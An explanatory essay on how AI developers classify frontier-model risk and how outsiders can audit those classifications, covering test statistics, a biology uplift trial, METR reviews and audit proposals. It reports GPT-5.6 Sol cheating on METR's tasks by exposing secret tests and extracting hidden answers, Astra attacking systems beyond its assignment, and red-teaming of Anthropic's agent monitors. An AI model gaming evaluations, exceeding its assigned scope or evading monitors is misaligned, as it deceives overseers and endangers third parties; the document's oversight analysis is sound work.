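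The decision flips at a miss rate of about 43%, and a real company is unlikely to know its miss rate that precisely. The result also depends on the prior. Starting from 30% instead of 10% would leave an 8.7% chance of danger even after the thorough test. Each new model tends to be more capable than the last, so the prior tends to rise, and the same score on the same test should reassure people less each time. Jackson and colleagues want developers to build much larger versions of this calculation, called Bayesian networks, that would combine many kinds of evidence about attackers and models and update the result as new evidence came in.

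The example also counts all the harm, regardless of who suffers it. A company that expected to bear only 20 of the 100 units of harm would set its own break-even at 25%. With that threshold, it could justify releasing the model without any test.

### Who has to prove what

A framework can treat a model as High only when tests show that it is, or it can treat a model as High unless tests rule that out. The two rules give opposite answers only when the evidence is poor. Under the first rule, people who want safeguards have to prove the model is dangerous, and a hasty test helps those who want to launch. Under the second, which is precautionary, people who want to launch without safeguards have to show that the model is not High. Anthropic took the precautionary approach when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, as did OpenAI when it first warned about Astra.

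The rule also changes what a company gains from better testing. Here is what four policies would cost over the same 1,000 invented models.

| Policy | Cost of safeguards | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release every model without safeguards | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Add safeguards to models that fail the hasty test | 650 | 6,000 | 6,650 |
| Add safeguards to every model | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
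| Add safeguards to models that fail the thorough test | 850 | 2,000 | 2,850 |

A company that has only the hasty test does better to ignore the result and apply safeguards in every case. It can then save money by developing the thorough test. Under a rule that requires safeguards only when danger is proven, the company would spend less on them with the hasty test than with the thorough one, as long as someone else suffered the harm.

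No test can reduce the chance of danger to zero, so "cannot rule out", taken literally, would apply to every model. Someone therefore has to decide how small a chance is small enough, which in the example is 5%. A company that says it can't rule out a dangerous ability, without giving a figure, could mean anything from a remote possibility to a 50% chance.

Precaution produces false alarms, and protecting every model in the example would put safeguards on 900 that don't need them. If safeguards cost 8 units instead of 5, the break-even would rise to 8%, and a model that had passed even the hasty test could be released without them. That cost should include work lost by legitimate biologists and security staff. Too much precaution also makes the label less informative. If every model is rated High, customers can infer only the original 10% chance that a model is dangerous, whereas 47% of the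 models that fail the thorough test are dangerous.

Even with the thorough test, more than half of the alarms are false, but it is still right to act on them. The best argument for tolerating so many false alarms is that a company can correct one by running a better test next month and removing the safeguards, but it can't undo an attack. This argument gets weaker the longer a company keeps a precautionary label without looking for evidence that would show whether the label is correct.

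### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

OpenAI's High threshold in biology depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help, and written tests suggest that it might. On one virology test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48%, while human experts averaged 22%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models like these help beginners in a laboratory.

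The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. In the summer of 2025, 77 of them, chosen at random, had access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on safe tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

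Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The models may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a higher share of the model group reached the step. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

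A company might call that a pass, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but far fewer people succeeded. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (here a rise from about 7% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so it would miss a doubling 64% of the time and a tripling 27% of the time. With those miss rates in the invented example, the chance of danger after a pass is 7.3% if doubling the odds is dangerous and 3.2% if only tripling them is. The break-even lies between the two, so the decision depends on how much help counts as "meaningful", and Hong and colleagues note that experts haven't agreed on that.

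The trial weakens the case for inferring danger from written tests. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may not know enough to spot such mistakes. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less useful, while those without them increasingly believed that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

Real attackers might do worse than the participants, because they would have to find their own laboratory and materials and combine the separate steps. But they might do better, because two in five participants with models never uploaded an image for analysis, everyone had only four hours of training in using the models, and newer models have since come out. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

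Anthropic uses experts to test models against its next biology threshold. In a trial that the consulting firm Deloitte designed, people with doctoral-level training wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning. Participants using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8 errors. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the warning level to 1.8, saying this better reflected the obstacles people face when they turn written instructions into lab work. It had said beforehand that the old level was very cautious and might change.

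Opus 4.6 users averaged 6.6 errors, so the model passed under both the old and new rules, although they had three days for the work, one fewer than Opus 4.5 users. The rule change will matter for later models, because an average of three errors would have triggered the old warning but won't trigger the new one.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's ability at software work with a "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person rather than how long the model runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

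When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same setup. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

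| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

All three rules have a flaw. Counting a stolen answer as a failure may underrate the model, which might have been able to do the work itself. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the resulting range extends to more than five years of full-time work. The narrower range of 5 to 40 hours covers only the uncertainty that remains once METR has decided to count cheating as failure. METR also suspects that the wording of its instructions affects how often a model cheats, so different prompts might have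 produced a different figure.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It had been much better able to assess an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR put that model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk step.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical in AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI, which suggested that Sol wasn't far ahead of its rivals. In terms of the invented example, METR relied on its prior. That is sensible for a model that looks like the next in a series, but it would fail for one that had jumped ahead of the trend, which testers most need to identify.

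METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's bad behaviour, because this meant OpenAI would probably have noticed something worse. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because such a model might have learned to avoid detection.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic used to rely on automated tasks to show that a model was below its threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't do the job. Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached the preset limits, scoring 0.604 on one set of tasks where the limit was 0.6. A model that can do the tasks may still be unable to do the job, so Anthropic also asked 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of the model for programming whether it could fully replace such a researcher. None thought it could.

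By the time of Opus 4.6, most of the automated tests no longer provided useful evidence, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The company deliberately included people who used the model less, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought it was already possible.

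Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The final count in the system card is none out of 16.

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the survey question, so the accurate count was 15 against replacement and one unclear. METR also objected to following up only the people whose answers implied danger, although the summaries it saw gave no sign of strong pressure. Some of the other 11 might also have changed their minds if asked.

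The wording of the survey was a bigger problem. Staff could see from its title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to decide on the next safety level, and a label above the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40% and ticked that box, Anthropic would have recorded a unanimous result. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. It also doubts that staff can judge such things accurately, because programmers in its own trials were poor at estimating how much AI helped.

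METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. It relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. A company can't have evidence from public use on launch day. METR also pointed out that a model could speed up AI progress dramatically while people still chose the direction of the research, a danger that would be missed by asking only whether the model can fully replace researchers.

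thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reached a similar view. He thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3 but that its system for deciding this had "broken down", and that every other company's system was worse.

Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as being in a "gray zone", where it couldn't cleanly rule out the ability. The rule it had applied to weapons risks from Claude Opus 4 the year before would have put the model above the threshold, but this time Anthropic announced that the model was below it. This made little practical difference, because Anthropic already had the security the higher classification required. It had also promised sabotage reports for such models, so that it wouldn't have to make hard calls near the threshold to stay within its policy.

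## Whether anyone outside the company can check a classification

How far an outsider can check a classification depends on what the company lets them see, and each part of a classification requires a different kind of access. METR could correct Anthropic's survey count for Opus 4.6 because Anthropic had shown it more than the public saw. Someone with only the system card couldn't have found the mistake.

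### Four things an outsider might check

If a company announces that a model's cybersecurity risk is High and that its safeguards are good enough for release, an outsider may doubt the test results, or accept them but think they justify a rating of Critical. She may also think the safeguards are weaker than the company believes, or suspect that executives approved the launch without following the company's own rule.

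| What to check | Access needed | Who has had it |
|---|---|---|
| The test result | The model before release, without its refusals and filters, plus good tools and enough time | The UK AI Security Institute, METR, Irregular and a few others, for some models |
| The step from result to level | Every relevant result, including awkward ones, and the company's reasoning | METR, for some of Anthropic's claims |
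| The strength of the safeguards | The protected system, permission to attack it, and details of the monitoring | Four private companies for Astra; METR for Anthropic's internal monitoring |
| Whether the decision followed the rule | Dated drafts, the advisers' recommendation, the approval, and interviews with the people involved | No outsider is known to get this routinely |

The test result is the easiest to check, because a second laboratory can run its own tests and compare. It helps if the company doesn't know the questions, because then it can't train its model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, as three Google DeepMind researchers put it, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect this guarantee to matter most in cybersecurity tests and in tests by government bodies.

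To check whether a company's results justify the risk level it assigned, an outsider needs to see everything the company weighed, since a company that chooses which results to show can make almost any level look right. Anthropic has let outsiders examine this step several times. For a review in 2025, METR received the internal evidence that Anthropic had used to place Claude Opus 4 below its next threshold for autonomy, along with an unredacted draft of a critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams. METR (2026) later read the full version of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. But even a reviewer with this much access takes some things on trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February Risk Report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, such as internal test suites. METR had seen some of it through other work with the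 company, but didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

Safeguards need to be tested by people who want to defeat them. METR's *Featured Research*, a list of its projects, includes a March 2026 exercise in which METR tried to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The four companies that tried to get past Astra's protections did similar work on a product for customers.

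A company's account of its internal advice is the hardest thing for outsiders to check. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said that its Safety Advisory Group had agreed with the company's reading of the framework. An outsider would have needed the group's written advice and its date to confirm this. A court could order OpenAI to produce these documents, and the European Commission can demand documents from developers, but neither routinely happens before a launch.

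### Four levels of audit

AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent experts verify companies' claims about safety and security, using confidential information. The experts would also judge each company's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

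The paper argues that publishing more documents wouldn't let outsiders check a classification, because much of the important detail is rightly secret and the rest takes an expert to interpret. Accountants face the same problem with a company's finances, so they read the private books and publish an opinion on them. An AI auditor would similarly examine the inside of the model, its training process, how the company divides computing power between projects, and its governance records, and could also interview staff. The audit would cover the whole company as well as its products, because a model can do harm before it is released, as the Hugging Face break-in showed six months after the paper was published.

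When a company announces that "independent experts reviewed our model," the experts may have spent a week using a chatbot or a year examining the company's records. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What she can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company provides | Mainly that a particular system has certain properties | The best of current practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
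| AAL-2 | More confidential information, and less on the company's word | Something about risk across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Few assumptions that she hasn't checked | Much the same, for the full range of systems and processes and with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence that would expose a dishonest company | That the company hasn't deceived her about anything important | Not yet feasible |

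If a company has placed a model just below High, an auditor at AAL-1 might report that the model she received scored what the company said it scored. At AAL-2 she might add that, according to internal records, staff hadn't kept repeating the tests until they got a low result. Only at AAL-4 could she rule out that the company had given her a weaker model than the one it was about to sell. The AAL-2 audit could satisfy a critic who thinks the company is careless, but a critic who thinks it is lying would need the AAL-4 audit, which nobody can yet carry out.

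Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to list its assumptions and to expire when one of them stops being true, for example because the company has retrained the model. System cards don't expire this way. A card from last spring stays online and looks as valid as it did at release, even if the company has since changed the software around the model.

Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which carry out assessments and would have more work if the proposal succeeded. That is a reason to look closely at how the proposal deals with bad auditors, though not a reason to reject its argument. The paper proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that would follow government-approved standards and could withdraw auditors' accreditation. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after auditors had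 approved the false accounts of Enron and other companies.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR carried out the deepest outside check of an AI company so far between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It wanted to find out whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI itself. The answer matters for classification because a model can cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research if AI could plausibly have doubled the pace of progress.

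*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to its review of Anthropic. According to METR's summary, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the material it saw included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, how much code employees wrote, and internal documents on research that AI had done by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic had agreed their scope beforehand and excluded especially sensitive subjects, and in a few cases it refused to provide information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. It audited records and depended on Anthropic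 for their accuracy.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

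That range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, its results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. It got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

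METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, and that other causes had mattered more at the end of 2025. Staff answering informal Slack polls with emoji claimed on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave the polls little weight. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would halt progress within a year, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times with new information.

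On the same day, 5 November, METR published a second document about the level itself. Anthropic's public report in August had said that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, which Brinsa describes, the company's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed what METR calls the company's "early warning threshold". METR also thought that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according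 to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Readers of the August report therefore got a firmer answer than Anthropic had reached internally on the point that decided the classification. They would have seen the doubt if the company had published "about two".

An auditor who had every figure might still be unable to settle the classification. Suppose that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI the company would be at 1.2 times the old pace, so AI has multiplied the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. If the true pace is three times the old one, the same calculation gives 3 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.1. Anthropic's threshold is 2, so the first result is below it and the second is above it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and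 thought that the company had already crossed the threshold. She has a good case, because the policy requires only that AI could *plausibly* have doubled the pace.

METR's public report omits much of the reasoning behind its conclusions. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic could remove any non-public information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing parts include a detailed description of the data and the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they hide. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

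The exercise was still very useful. METR contradicted Anthropic's public account, and Anthropic let it do so. thezvi reports that METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, so they weren't just confirming what they already believed. The internal data also affected the result. Leaving out the newest unreleased models lowers the estimate from 1.9 to about 1.7, a difference no one outside the company could have measured.

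### The UK institute's tests of Astra

The UK AI Security Institute checked a test result by testing the model directly. It had access to Astra before the release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

OpenAI had reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules in the company's alignment tests. But when the Institute ran both models in simulated networks, Astra sometimes attacked systems outside its assignment unprompted, and did so several times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported in September.

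OpenAI and the Institute may both be right about their own tests. A model could follow rules more reliably in ordinary work and still be more inclined to overreach when told to hack, especially if it is better at hacking. The Institute tested Astra without the filters that would stop many customers from getting this far, so its results don't measure how often Astra would attack someone in practice. But the missing filters don't explain the difference, because OpenAI's claim was about the model's own behaviour, and a filter blocks an action without making the model less inclined to try it. Someone who read only OpenAI's figures would have thought Astra behaved better than the other model in every respect.

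The Institute's findings came out on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. OpenAI may have known of them earlier, but its customers couldn't take them into account until then. The Institute has no legal power to demand a model or delay a launch. It also didn't test whether Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a question OpenAI's leadership still decided alone.

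### How Boeing's rating of one function limited the scrutiny it got

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. American rules grade the possible failures of such a system as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A catastrophic failure may happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and a major one no more than once in 100,000.

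Boeing graded an unwanted activation of its MCAS software in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. According to the House of Representatives investigation, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that the most rigorous failure analyses were compulsory only for hazardous and catastrophic failures, so Boeing didn't have to do them for MCAS. The software relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings in October 2018 and March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

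The Federal Aviation Administration might have questioned the grade, but it had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Boeing gave MCAS far more power to move the tail during development, and key engineers at the agency later said they hadn't known. The House investigators also found that Boeing staff had discussed in 2013 how to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, because that would mean more certification work and pilot training.

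AI companies' ratings also determine how much scrutiny a model gets. OpenAI's staff don't have to show that safeguards work for a model just below High, and Anthropic's automatic outside review doesn't apply to models below the threshold for automated research. A company that rates a model too low can therefore miss the review that might have corrected the rating. METR could question Anthropic's August verdict because the company had invited it in.

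In December 2020, Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA must now approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on the FAA's behalf, and managers who put pressure on those employees face penalties. Most relevant to AI, the FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react before it delegates the review of a critical design feature. Even if Boeing's calculations for MCAS were sound, its grade was wrong because of what it had assumed about pilots. An auditor examining a "below High" rating would similarly do well to start with the assumptions, such as the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it fails a test for it.

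The law kept delegation because the agency doesn't have enough engineers to do without it. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the same law reported that Boeing's employees in these roles could still face retaliation.

### Embedded evaluators, an accord and two states

In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with almost the same access as an employee. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator present when executives approve a launch could check whether they followed their own rule. Outsiders now see less of this step than of any other part of a classification.

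The pledge has to improve on conditions like those of a METR review from October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but did neither. The reviewers had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new terms for evaluators, and they expect different conditions next time.

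On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories promised internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company could keep its promise by hiring a lenient auditor and giving it little access. Still, a chief executive who has signed in public will find it awkward to have no auditor at all.

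Illinois put outside auditing into law in 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which AVERI endorsed. MINT Research describes auditors' access to confidential information as becoming a legal obligation. The legal obligation matters more than any detail of the audits, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement after one unpleasant finding. California is taking a smaller step with a public register of AI auditors, which helps customers and officials find auditors. Whether it also helps them identify good ones depends on what auditors must show to be listed and whether they are removed for bad work. For that reason, Brundage and colleagues want accreditation with several tiers and specialisms.

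### Who chooses the evaluator

A company usually decides which outside reviewers get access, so a reviewer who hopes to return has a reason to be lenient. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on donations and on companies that give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Losing access could hurt an organisation like METR more than losing a fee.

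In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and by August Anthropic had given METR more access than before. That is reassuring, but it shows only how one company treated one critic. Another company could choose not to invite METR, and the public would have no review to read. Under OpenAI's framework, the company decides whether a release warrants outside testing.

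Outside checks are less reliable when the company pays its auditor. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that turned out to be false. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and that people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it has audited. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the company. One option would be a levy on all large developers, with a public body choosing the auditor. This seems better than relying on auditors' integrity, though the public body would have to be able to tell good auditors from bad ones.

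### Redactions

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in METR's report. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could serve as "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR is worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

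The second reason is serious. If a particular technique is doubling the speed of progress, publishing it would help careless developers everywhere. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell which redactions protect the public and which protect the company, and Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to investors when it made them. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

METR's right to say when a redaction matters helps readers judge how to treat its conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR told readers that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Readers can therefore treat the report as an argument. In November, METR told them that most of the best evidence was missing, which makes that assessment closer to expert testimony. In the 2025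 pilot review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm in a checklist the assumptions on which its assessment relied, but couldn't publish the answers.

Letting someone besides Anthropic read the full report would help more than redacting less of it. Brundage and colleagues would give full audit reports to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. thezvi, who wanted fewer redactions but preferred this report to none, suggests that Congress ask for the unredacted version and subpoena it if necessary. Either approach would let someone besides Anthropic judge whether the redactions were justified, without revealing the redacted material to competitors.

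### Short deadlines

METR had eleven weeks, which was long by the standards of the field but short for the question. Two and a half people worked for that time, the equivalent of one person working for a little over half a year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training two more internal models between August and October, while the assessment was under way. METR published its doubts about the models of 15 July on 5 November, 16 weeks later.

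Outsiders have less time to check a classification before a launch. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after it confirmed the Critical rating. Testers with early access had longer, but an expert who first learned of the rating from the announcement had only two days to object.

Companies object that long reviews would hold back useful products and let rivals get ahead. Outsiders can shorten the review by starting earlier. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and know its history before anyone proposes releasing it. Brundage and colleagues also suggest reserving periodic, deep audits for things that change slowly, such as who makes decisions, and using automated monitoring for things that change every week.

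### Pauses

Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, as Mynavi News reported when Amodei set out his principles for a law. Critics objected that nobody outside the company could verify the delay. They were right that the public can't, since it has no access to Anthropic's computers or schedule.

To verify the delay, an evaluator would need the company's original schedule and a record of how it used its computing power. The record would have to show that no such training run took place during those weeks. Anthropic gave METR figures on training compute for another purpose, so this is practical, though the evaluator would also have to check that staff hadn't continued similar work and called it an experiment. The schedule matters because the company gives up nothing by announcing a delay until January if the data centre wasn't going to be ready before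 then anyway.

OpenAI's pauses are no easier to check. Without dates for the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, even an investigator with full access to the company's records wouldn't know which weeks to examine.

Companies could fix most of this with little effort by telling an embedded evaluator the planned start date of every large training run in advance. If Anthropic later announced a six-week delay, the evaluator could check the planned and delayed start dates against the computing records and publish the length of the delay in days. Rivals would learn nothing from that figure about how the company trains its models.
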